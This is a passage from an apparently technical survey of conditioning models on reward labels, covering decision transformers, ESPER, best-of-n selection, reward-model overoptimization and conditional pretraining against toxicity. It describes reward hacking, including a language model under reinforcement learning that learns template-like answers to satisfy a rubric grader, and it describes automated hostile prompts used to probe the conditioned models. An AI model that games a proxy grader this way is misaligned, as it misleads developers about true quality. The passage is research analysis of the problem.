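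Another test used a version of Connect Four in which the opponent plays perfectly, except that it fails to block in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The first player can always win with perfect play, but can also win by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column if the opponent fails to block. Half of the training games came from a player who used the stacking strategy, so conditioning on a win selects both skilled play and lucky stacking. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the decision transformer reached the goal 57% of the time at best. Training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them made no difference.

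### Conditions for return conditioning to work

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which a policy earns close to what the user requests:

1. The recorded player reached the requested return from the starting situation with a probability of at least α. This is the selected fraction q for an exact score.
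2. The environment is nearly deterministic. Whatever the policy does, the reward and the next situation differ from their usual values with a probability of at most ε.
3. The target stays consistent during the episode, so that the program subtracts each reward from it as a decision transformer does.

For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall then has a limit:

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

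The factor 1/α makes high targets risky in a random environment. In a one-step task with ε = 0.001, the policy can fall short of a target by at most 0.004 if half the episodes reached it. If only one episode in 1,000 did, the limit is just over 1, which is more than the largest possible reward, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. When ε is zero, the policy earns exactly the return the user requests, if some episodes reached that return. The theorem doesn't cover targets beyond the best return in the data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance drops sharply for such targets.

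A small example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how much a policy's performance can depend on the return it is conditioned on. A safe action always gives a return of 0.99, a gamble gives 1 once in 100 tries and 0 otherwise, and the recorded player chose each half the time. Only the gamble ever gives 1, so conditioning on 1 makes the policy gamble every time, for an average return of 0.01, compared with the recorded player's 0.5. Conditioning on 0.99 makes it choose the safe action every time, so a target slightly below the best return solves the problem in this case.

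In another of their examples, no target works well. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad action pays 1 with probability 0.01. All other payoffs are 0. The recorded player took the good action only 1% of the time and averaged about 0.02. The episodes that returned 1 are split evenly between the two actions, so the policy takes each half the time and averages 0.5, compared with 0.99 for the good action alone. Brandfonbrener and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure because the result is far from optimal, but it is also a large improvement by Russo's measure.

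Even without randomness, good episodes may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane, with a reward of 1 inside a goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere. The data came from a random walk. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to get a positive return. Methods based on dynamic programming estimate the value of each step and combine information across episodes, so they don't need whole successful episodes. They also don't need a nearly deterministic environment or a well-chosen target, but in practice they are often unstable and hard to debug.

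### Repairs

Paster and colleagues propose replacing the return in each label with an average that luck can't influence. Their method, ESPER, has three steps:

1. A network sorts the episodes into groups. Training penalizes any grouping that helps a second network predict the environment's random responses, so the groups reflect what the player did and not how the dice fell.
2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
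3. A return-conditioned policy trains on those averages instead of the original returns.

In the three-action example, each group contains the episodes with one action. The gamble's label becomes −2.5 even for episodes in which it succeeded, and a request for 1 produces only the safe action. In the game 2048, ESPER reached the goal 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the decision transformer and 70% for a strong method based on dynamic programming. In Connect Four, ESPER's best average was 0.99 out of 1. The paper gives conflicting Connect Four figures for the decision transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text, but both are lower than ESPER's.

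The method needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results vary with the training settings and the groups it happens to find. While working on a repair of their own, Yang and colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier version of the supporting theorem. The corrected theorem requires the policy to remember the whole episode.

ESPER does not protect against exploits. A bug that yields a high reward every time gives its group a high average, because the reward doesn't depend on luck. Removing the lucky episodes from the top of the scale could even raise the exploit's share of the episodes left there.

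*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of ordinary return conditioning, which can't reliably join the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another. At every step, its method, R²CSL, replaces the consistent target with the highest remaining return that any recorded episode achieved from the current situation. In one example, three recorded episodes have total returns of 75, 80 and 81. A decision transformer conditioned on a return of 81 can repeat that episode, while R²CSL can earn more by switching to a better continuation partway through.

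Liu and colleagues prove that this is never worse than a consistent target, using a result of Brandfonbrener and colleagues that assumes a deterministic environment. Under the same assumption, they prove that an extended version, which updates the recorded returns in several passes, produces a policy as good as any that uses only recorded actions, given enough passes. In tests on nine datasets of simulated robot movement, one version of R²CSL had a combined score of 602, while a simpler return-conditioned policy scored between 491 and 524, depending on its fixed target. Adding R²CSL to a decision transformer raised the combined score only from 673 to 688.

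The method's strength becomes a weakness when outcomes depend on chance, because the highest return recorded from a situation may have come from luck. In the example with payoffs of 0.99 and 1, R²CSL would request 1 and gamble every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily far from optimal, and they call this an open problem for return conditioning. An exploit in the data creates a similar risk. If it produced the highest return recorded from a situation, R²CSL requests that return whenever the situation comes up, even if the episode began with a modest target.

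### Why text generation is different

When a language model writes a response, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each transition is deterministic because it only adds the chosen token to the text. Sampling one token at a time from the exact conditioned policy therefore gives the distribution p(x | label) from Bayes' rule. In a game with dice, sampling moves from the conditioned policy doesn't give the corresponding distribution over games, because conditioning can change the player's moves but not the rolls.

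This also means that conditioning can change a text model's behavior a lot. If the labeler always gives the same response the same label, chance plays no part after the response is written, so every output of an exactly conditioned model carries the requested label, however rare that label was before. The improvement in the two-lever example was tiny because chance affected the outcome after the choice. When a whole response counts as one action, the action-influence is 1/q − 1, where q is the label's probability before conditioning, so the chi-squared limit is 999 for a label that one response in 1,000 earns.

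Real models only approximate the conditioned policy, and Russo limits the effect of that error too. If Δ is the amount by which the model's prediction loss on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible loss, its labeled success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$$

M accounts for differences between the situations in successful episodes and those the new policy reaches. In text generation it equals 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 per response changes the success rate, again measured only by the label, by at most ten percentage points.

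Luck matters again when other people or systems affect the outcome. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with randomness a policy can't control, because a user's reply may depend on things the model can't know. A high rating for a whole conversation may therefore reflect an easygoing user. For a single response scored by a fixed reward model, ESPER would have no luck to average away. In a deterministic setting, its ideal grouping puts each episode in its own group and uses the original score as the label, so any mistake in that score stays in the training data.

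## Experiments that raise the target or the strength of selection

Several research groups have raised the score they request from a model, or selected more strictly among its outputs, and measured what happened. Results often improve at first and then get worse. That curve can have three different causes:

- The target lies outside the data. Few or no training items carry the requested label, so the model has to extrapolate.
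- The high scores in the data came from luck, which the model can't repeat.
- The labeler can be fooled. The output gets the requested score but is bad.

When the labeler is fooled, scores stay high while quality falls, but both fall when the target lies outside the data or the recorded successes were lucky. An experiment can therefore detect a fooled labeler only if it measures quality independently of the labels. Most game experiments don't, because researchers report the same score they used to label the training data. If a model learned to exploit a scoring bug, its reported score would rise and the experiment would look like a success.

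### Sweeping the target of a decision transformer

Chen and colleagues gave their trained decision transformers a wide range of target returns and recorded the average return for each. Requested and actual returns were highly correlated on every task. In the Atari game Pong, and with the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker, the two returns matched almost perfectly. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the model could also use targets above the best return in its data, which the researchers took as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate.

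For their main Atari results, they considered targets of one, three and five times the best return in the data. They chose targets of about the best return for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the best return for Qbert and Seaquest. In a side experiment, raising the Qbert target from 2,500 to 14,000 made no significant difference to performance. The targets and the reported scores may use different scales. If 2,500 is about five times the best return in the Qbert data, that best return is about 500, yet a model that simply imitated the same data averaged 2,464 points.

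Chen and colleagues requested an expert's return for most of the simulated robots. For HalfCheetah, they found that requesting half an expert's return worked better, because the recordings of that robot had relatively low returns.

They also tested selection without any target, by training a model to imitate only the small share of the data with the highest returns. The effect depended on how much data there was. With plentiful recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the score rose from 27.6 when the model imitated everything to 58.6 with the top 25% and 70.6 with the top 10%, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The Atari experiments used only 1% of the available recordings, and stricter selection lowered scores from 138.9 with all the data to 28.5 with the top 10% in Breakout, and from 85.2 to 2.5 in Pong. A shortage of training data is enough to explain this decline, without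 any exploits. The decision transformer, which learned from all the episodes, scored 267.5 in Breakout and 106.1 in Pong.

### Requests beyond the best recorded return

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover focused on targets outside the data. They compared the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network, on D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. RvS picks an action based on the current situation and the average reward per remaining step that the user requests.

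On a dataset in which most episodes had low returns, RvS followed the target up to roughly the best recorded return, but its performance dropped quickly at higher targets. It was much more reliable on two datasets with better episodes. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop, because the physics of these simulated robots is deterministic. RvS had probably seen too few good episodes to learn how to act on a high target.

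The decision transformer's performance held steady on all three datasets, even with targets far above the best recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring those targets. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weight each entry in its input, and the requested return is a separate entry to which the model can give little weight. To test this, they merged each return with the situation into a single entry. The altered model followed its target closely, and its performance fell quickly once the target was outside the range of the data. The original model's stability at extreme targets thus seems to have come from ignoring them.

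Performance can depend heavily on the target. When Nguyen and colleagues requested an expert's return from RvS on one HalfCheetah dataset, it scored −0.4, about as well as random actions. The published RvS scores did not show this problem because they came from targets tuned separately for each environment. In a comparison on three walker datasets, the best target was 80% of the best recorded return for one and 100% for the other two.

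Nguyen and colleagues then gave high-return episodes more weight in training and taught the model to treat requests above the recorded maximum like requests for the best recorded episodes. To teach this, they took episodes in the top 5% by return, randomly raised their labels past the maximum, and penalized the model if its actions moved away from the recorded ones. The HalfCheetah score rose from −0.4 to 40.4, and the RvS average over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5.

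This makes extreme requests predictable, but it assumes that the best-scoring episodes are worth copying. If they contained an exploit, the extra weight would make it more common in training, and every request above the maximum would steer the model toward the exploit.

### Models that barely respond to the target

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a decision transformer on recordings of a simulated robot called Ant and examined its first attention layer. Most of the attention went to the entries that describe the robot's situation, and very little went to the requested return. The model also overshot every target by a wide margin, so it performed much better than requested when the target was mediocre.

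Tanaka and colleagues wanted accurate control in both directions, for example to create game opponents at different skill levels. They redesigned the network so that it processes the requested returns separately and can't skip them. This reduced the average gap between requested and actual returns by 54.9% on simulated robot tasks and 34.4% on Atari games.

The problem persists in newer models. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several variants of the decision transformer on targets spaced 100 points apart, with 30 episodes per target, and consistently found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. For HalfCheetah, changing the target had almost no effect. This conflicts with the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported for the same robot. Differences in the model variants, the recordings or the range of targets might explain the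 discrepancy.

A flat curve is weak evidence that extreme requests are safe. A model that does not respond to its target behaves much the same whether the requested score is good or the maximum, whatever the data contain. A later model that uses its labels properly could reproduce an exploit that the earlier model never reached.

Yang and Zhang's own method adds a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Training penalizes the policy if raising the target makes it choose an action that the critic rates lower. They prove that as the target grows without limit, the policy's choice approaches the critic's top-rated action, provided that the data cover all possible actions. This prevents erratic behavior at extreme targets, but it also makes the policy rely on the critic there, so the policy could choose an action that the critic badly overrates. Yang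 and Zhang try to limit such errors by using only how the critic ranks actions, because the sizes of its estimates are often inaccurate.

### Raising the target of a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image, a design or a plan of action remains. In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how such models respond to higher targets in three settings.

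The first was Hopper, where the diffusion model generated a whole episode with the requested return and a second network worked out the actions to produce it. Li and colleagues averaged the actual return over 10 episodes for each target. This average fell once the target went beyond 320, although the theoretical maximum is 400, so impossible targets can't fully explain the decline. High returns may have been too rare in the data for the model to learn them well. The game score was the only measure of quality, so the experiment provides no evidence about exploits.

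Their explanation weighs two effects. A higher target gives the model a stronger signal to move toward high-scoring outputs. It also increases the distribution shift, meaning the mismatch between the training data and the output that the user wants. At low targets the stronger signal wins, and at high targets the mismatch does. Li and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the average true quality falls short of the target t:

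$$t - E[V] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_1 + \mathcal{E}_2 + \mathcal{E}_3$$

- $\mathcal{E}_1$ is the labeler's average error on items that carry the requested label.
- $\mathcal{E}_2$ is the generator's error among plausible designs, the kind found in the training data.
- $\mathcal{E}_3$ is the quality lost when the generator produces implausible designs.

This separates errors by the labeler ($\mathcal{E}_1$) from errors that arise when the generator reaches the edge of its data ($\mathcal{E}_2$ and $\mathcal{E}_3$). In the case that Li and colleagues work out fully, true quality is linear in a design's features, apart from a penalty for implausible designs. If plausible designs vary in d independent ways, the bound on $\mathcal{E}_2$ grows in proportion to the target t when t is below d, and in proportion to t² when t is above d. With d = 16, raising the target from 8 to 16 doubles the bound, and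 raising it from 32 to 64 quadruples it.

Extra items with true quality ratings reduce $\mathcal{E}_1$, and extra unrated items, which the labeler then scores, reduce $\mathcal{E}_2$, but slowly. The bound on $\mathcal{E}_2$ shrinks as the inverse sixth root of the number of unrated items, so halving it takes 64 times as many.

Li and colleagues tested this account on artificial product designs. Each design had 64 features, but the plausible ones varied in only 16 independent ways, and implausible designs received a large quality penalty. As the target rose, the designs moved further from the plausible ones, and their average true quality at first rose almost in proportion and then fell. In this example of extremal Goodhart, the labeler couldn't have predicted the fall because it had learned only from plausible designs, none of which had received the penalty.

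### Images with two separate scores

The image experiment measured the labeler's score and the underlying reward separately. Li and colleagues replaced the last layer of an existing image-recognition network with random numbers and treated the network's output as the true reward. This reward turned out to favor colorful, vivid natural scenes over dull ones. They then trained a second network to predict that reward from a set of small photographs and used its predictions to steer Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

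At each step, the steering changes the image in the direction that raises the predicted reward. If μ(x) is the predicted reward of image x, the size and direction of the change follow from

$$\frac{t-\mu(x)}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_x \mu(x)$$

where σ² is a setting that controls the overall strength and ∇μ(x) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The push is proportional to the gap between the target and the current prediction. For an image with a predicted reward of 1, a target of 16 pushes five times as hard as a target of 4.

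Li and colleagues tried five targets from 1 to 16 at five strengths, with 100 images for each combination. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward. The labeler increasingly overrated the images that its own predictions had helped to produce. In another test, with the prompts "A cat with a glass of water" and "An astronaut on the horseback", raising the target from 2 to 10 first made the images more colorful and vivid, then visibly degraded them.

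The growing gap is evidence that the steering exploited the labeler's errors, with two reservations. The "true" reward was a random network's response to color, not a measure of image quality, so even a perfect predictor could have led to garish images. Steering by the labeler's predictions also only approximates conditioning, because a strong push along ∇μ(x) can move an image outside the base distribution, where neither network was trained.

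### Designing molecules with a predictor

The same difficulty arises in protein design, where laboratory tests are expensive and designers use predictors to score most candidates. Li and colleagues point out that a protein too unlike natural ones is likely to be unstable, so a design can score well and still be useless.

Researchers have disagreed about how closely a search should stay near known designs. *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018) argues that a fixed model of plausible designs, trained on the initial data, can restrict the search unnecessarily. Other researchers had defended such constraints for keeping the search among feasible designs.

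A follow-up, *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019), is more cautious. It starts with a model of plausible designs and conditions that model on a high rating from the predictor. The predictor may be badly wrong about designs unlike those in its training data, but the model of plausible designs assigns such designs low probability. The model does not protect against faulty designs that look plausible.

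### Best-of-n with proxy and gold scores

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, gives a cleaner test of the labeler. Every candidate comes from the unchanged model, which doesn't have to extrapolate to an unfamiliar target. If a fixed reward model scores the finished text, the score doesn't depend on luck either. When quality falls as n rises, the labeler must be giving higher scores to worse outputs.

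Best-of-n sampling produces roughly what a perfectly trained conditional model would produce if asked for a top-1/n response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-n as practical because it needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but warns that picking the top-scoring response can worsen exploitation of a flawed reward model.

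Gao and colleagues measured the effect of stricter selection using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model supplied the preference data for training smaller proxy reward models. In the experiments on reward-model size, the language model had 1.2 billion parameters and each proxy was trained on 90,000 data points. The researchers then selected outputs by proxy score and checked them against the gold score. As selection became stricter, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

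If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution, the gold score for best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α measures the initial benefit of selection and β the damage from the proxy's errors. Both change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak for different sizes.

The formula puts the peak at d = α/2β. The benefit falls to zero at twice that value of d, where the divergence is four times as large. Under this formula, a best-of-n gold score that peaked at n = 100 would return to its starting level only at about n = 5 million. The computation needed to draw so many samples discourages extreme selection. A user who asks a conditionally trained model for a one-in-a-million label needs to generate only one output, so computation doesn't discourage extreme requests in the same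 way.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold model compared these in pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons for training the proxies. To test the proxies, the researchers drew 8,192 new responses to each of 128 other prompts and tried values of n up to 8,192.

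The highest gold score at any tested n was nearly linear in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. Either way, the returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, although the fit was slightly looser.

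Aouad and colleagues back this with a theorem about an idealized case in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the selection method has a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), stricter selection can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. For best-of-n, K is about log n, so ten times as many comparisons can support about ten times as many samples.

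The theorem limits the possible gain but doesn't predict a fall. The experiments also set n by finding the peak in the gold score, which developers usually can't observe. In both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues, the independent measure is another reward model, so any fault shared by the gold model and its proxy would go unnoticed and the curve would look better than it should.

### Which best-of-n curves fall

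Problems with known answers avoid that weakness, since a program can check whether a response is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Under standard best-of-n, accuracy rose with n and then fell. The paper's alternative subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score, so unfamiliar responses need a higher score to win. With this change, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

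*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that as the number of samples n grows, accuracy rises steadily on some datasets and eventually declines on others. It explains the difference by comparing the upper tails of score distributions, whereas earlier work studied the tail of a single distribution. Where accuracy declines, a few wrong answers have the highest scores and are selected once n is large enough to include them, as in the earlier table of exploits.

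The paper also proposes stopping the sampling early. On datasets where accuracy would have fallen, this improves results and takes much less computation. Where accuracy rises steadily, early stopping does not improve it, and sampling for longer is in principle better. Moderate selection is therefore useful only when the labeler's mistakes are near the top of the scale.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible curves for true quality as selection gets stricter:

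- It keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

Each of these curves changes direction at most once. If quality rises and then falls, a developer who can measure true quality on a small set of examples can search for the peak efficiently. The paper calls this peak the hacking threshold, because selection beyond it keeps changing the output without improving it. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot locate the threshold.

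Another way to weaken selection is soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring candidate but not always the top one. It chooses a candidate with score s with probability proportional to e^(βs), where β sets how strongly the score counts. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. As n grew, ordinary best-of-n increasingly picked actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers then fixed n at 75 and compared four values of β with ordinary best-of-n on 60 cases, repeating each ten times. They measured how often the robot completed its task safely and how often it broke a safety constraint. No value of β was best on both measures for every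 type of scoring error tested, and the researchers describe the benefit as modest.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take exploitation further because it changes the model that produces the candidates. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions. An inexpensive model graded each answer against a written list of criteria, and its grades were the proxy score. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model graded answers to a separate set of questions to provide the gold score.

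Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The researchers point out that a constant bias in a grader would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that the gold grader's errors might have changed as the answers changed. However, the answers had become more uniform and template-like, which suggests that the model had found superficial ways to satisfy the criteria. For example, a bulleted summary at the start can earn credit for being "well-organized" on any question, regardless of the answer's content.

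Best-of-n can select such an answer only if the unchanged model writes one. Reinforcement learning rewards such answers at every step, so a rare answer style can become the model's default. A model trained once on a fixed set of labeled data is closer to best-of-n in this respect, since its base distribution doesn't shift toward whatever the labeler overrates.

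## Language models trained on reward-model labels

In the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, requesting "good" text cut the average toxicity score of the output by more than 90%. Detoxify assigned the training tags and also scored the output, so the drop could mean that the model wrote less abuse or that it wrote abuse Detoxify doesn't recognize. Human ratings from similar experiments suggest that the improvement is mostly real, but they would probably miss a rare exploit.

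### Three labelers and six training methods

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. There were three tasks, each with its own labeler:

- **Toxicity.** To get the "good" tag, a sentence needed a toxicity probability of at most about 0.00056 from Detoxify.
- **Personal information.** Scrubadub, a program that combines fixed patterns with a name recognizer, counts items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names. Only sentences with no detected items were "good".
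- **Code style.** The style checker, pycodestyle, scored 1.5 million Python files. Here the tags applied to single lines, and only lines with no breaches of the style guide were "good".

In a later version of the paper, Korbak and colleagues add that tagging sentences or lines worked substantially better than tagging larger units, the approach used in earlier work.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares conditional training with standard training and with four other methods that use the same scores. Filtering drops documents with low average scores. Unlikelihood training makes low-scoring sentences less probable. Reward-weighted regression gives each sentence a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's predicted score.

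The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the labeler used in training. For the toxicity task this was Detoxify, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The average probability was 0.0141 for standard training and 0.0011 for conditional training. The worst samples improved by a similar factor, and the average was still falling when training ended.

Conditional training also had the best score for personal information, but filtering scored better on code style. The two regression methods improved only slightly over standard training, and unlikelihood training made a large difference only on toxicity.

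Using the feedback from the start worked better than adding it later. The final score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 when the researchers introduced feedback halfway through, and 0.0023 when they used it only for about the last tenth.

### Hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models against prompts designed to provoke bad output. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, generated the prompts in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers gave it four earlier prompts, chosen mostly from the successful ones, and it generated 20 more. The conditional model received the "good" tag before each prompt.

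Conditional training kept average scores for toxicity and personal information up to ten times lower than standard training did, even after ten rounds of attack. But scores were still rising for every method, so more rounds would probably have raised them further.

The conditional model has a weakness that appears on the most effective prompts but not in the averages. For toxicity, the worst prompt the researchers list drew an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one. For personal information, the conditional model scored higher, with a list of email addresses drawing 0.058, while the worst prompt for the standard model drew 0.036. The conditional model also had the higher worst-case score on code style, 0.71 against 0.41, although that score included the prompt itself, so a badly formatted prompt could raise it.

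Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, offer an explanation for such failures. A standard language model has to guess from the preceding text what kind of document it is continuing:

$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\; P(w \mid h, g)$$

Here w is the next token, h is the text before it, and g is the kind of text. Whoever writes the prompt controls P(g | h), the model's guess about the kind of text. An explicit "good" tag is supposed to replace this guess, but it is only one token among many. For example, five email addresses in a row are strong evidence that a sixth comes next, whichever tag the text starts with.

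### Ability and diversity

Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how far each model's output distribution was from that of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training best combined low toxicity scores with closeness to GPT-3. It was also slightly more accurate than standard training at predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the conditionally trained toxicity model averaged 71.4 points, compared with 72.1 for standard training. For the personal-information models, conditional training averaged 72.5 and standard training 72.1.

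Unlikelihood training was the most robust method against toxic prompts, with a toxicity score of only 0.008 on its worst listed prompt, but its accuracy on the last-word test was very low. A developer who looked only at Detoxify's scores would have chosen a badly damaged model.

Conditional training made word choice less varied across samples, as expected from a method that selects part of the base distribution. It did not cause serious repetition within samples.

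In the code experiment, Korbak and colleagues also ran the models' solutions to programming problems, a test that didn't depend on the labeler. With the "good" tag in the prompt, the conditional model solved fewer problems than the standard model, although its code followed the style guide better. Pycodestyle was never meant to check whether code works, so this isn't strictly a labeling error. Most of the other feedback methods also did worse than standard training, so the cause may be the training rather than the request for "good" code. Even so, a developer who used the style score to judge whether the code worked would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

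### What the labeler's score can't show

In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues also compare models trained with different thresholds for the "good" tag. They measure the labeler's score for the output and the distance from GPT-3, and they used the same two measures to choose the thresholds for their main experiments.

This comparison of strict and moderate targets can't detect overoptimization. If a stricter threshold gave the model a larger share of abuse that Detoxify misses, the toxicity score would still fall and the distance from GPT-3 might hardly change, so the stricter threshold would look better.

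The researchers later said that they had preferred cautious thresholds and that "good" covered only about the safest 5% of sentences, which limits the growth of any exploit to a factor of 20. Most sentences tagged "bad" were therefore harmless. With q at 5%, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{good}) = p(\text{toxic}) \times \frac{p(\text{good} \mid \text{toxic})}{0.05}$$

Asking for "good" text therefore reduces true toxicity only if Detoxify tags fewer than 5% of toxic sentences as "good". That seems likely for blunt insults, which a toxicity classifier should rarely place among the safest text, but it is less certain for sarcasm or coded slurs.

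The gap between score and quality also depends on the task. The style checker applies published rules, so its score comes close to defining the style it measures. Scrubadub's name recognizer flags people, places and organizations, including public ones, so a sentence about the mayor of Paris can count as a privacy problem. A model can get the "good" tag by avoiding all names.

The evaluation's sampling settings cut off unlikely continuations, which would make a rare exploit harder to find. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, about twice the limit for a "good" sentence. This could be because a few bad samples raised the average, because the researchers scored whole samples instead of single sentences, or because the model followed the tag imperfectly.

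The researchers acknowledge that rule-based checkers and classifiers trained on human preferences are limited and subject to reward hacking. They suggest a better reward model as the remedy.

### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, supply the kind of measurement that the tagging experiment lacks. They reduced the toxicity of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and asked people to rate the results. They tried three methods, alone and in combination:

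- They trained on text that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, rated as safe. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents.
- They generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a second classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed.
- They steered the model's internal activity away from predicted toxicity, using a method called PPLM.

For 87% of toxic prompts, Perspective classified at least one of the original model's 25 continuations as toxic. Using all three methods together reduced this share to 8%.

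Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 samples per setting. They included extra samples with high toxicity scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this. The average human toxicity rating also fell, roughly in step with Perspective's scores. If the methods had mainly produced abuse that Perspective misses, the human ratings would have stayed high.

After strong detoxification, people judged most samples with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75 to be harmless. Many false alarms involved words for minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the model trained on the most heavily filtered text.

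This has the same statistical cause as the exploits at the top of a score distribution. Removing the truly toxic text increases the share of false alarms in what the classifier still flags. Part of the 0.0011 that remained in the tagging experiment may therefore be false alarms, in which case true toxicity was even lower than the score.

The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 after the strictest training filter, and to 0.17 with the output filter added. It returned to 0.49 when the researchers added PPLM. Correlation can also fall when the remaining scores are close together, so these figures don't prove that the methods exploited the classifier.

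### Errors that exclude good text

A labeler can also fail to give harmless text the best label. Perspective was more likely to rate tweets as toxic if they were in African-American English than if they were in White-aligned English. After the strictest training filter, Perspective still flagged continuations as toxic more often for prompts in African-American English (22%) than for prompts in White-aligned English (14%). Human raters found similarly low toxicity in both groups.

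Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering made the model worse at predicting text by and about marginalized groups. Conditional training keeps such text in the training data, so the model can still learn from it. But if the labeler rarely tags such text "good", the model will rarely produce it when conditioned on that tag.

Standard measures of a language model's ability may not reveal this. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, even the texts it dislikes most. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering then raises the prediction loss by at most

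$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

per token, where n is the length of the text. With ε = 0.05 and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.03, only about 1% of their original model's loss of 2.4. A filter that rejected 95% of all text about female actors would hardly change the figure. The distance from GPT-3 in the tagging experiment is also based on the probabilities of whole texts, so a small change there is weak evidence that the labeler treats subjects fairly.

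### How far the human ratings transfer

There are good reasons to apply the main result to conditional training. Detoxify and the second classifier that Welbl and colleagues used were both trained on rated online comments from the same source. Choosing among several continuations by score is a form of selection, as is requesting a label. If toxicity classifiers were easy to fool by accident, the human ratings should have shown some sign of it.

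But the selection was milder. The output filter selected from at most four continuations, so it could make an exploit at most four times as common, while a 5% threshold could make one up to 20 times as common. The training filter kept 22% of documents, and document scores are not directly comparable with scores for single sentences.

The human sample was also too small to rule out rare failures. About 105 of the 300 samples in each setting came from the lowest quarter of Perspective's scale, where any abuse it missed would score. If 1% of the text in that range were abusive, there would be a 35% chance that the sample included none of it.

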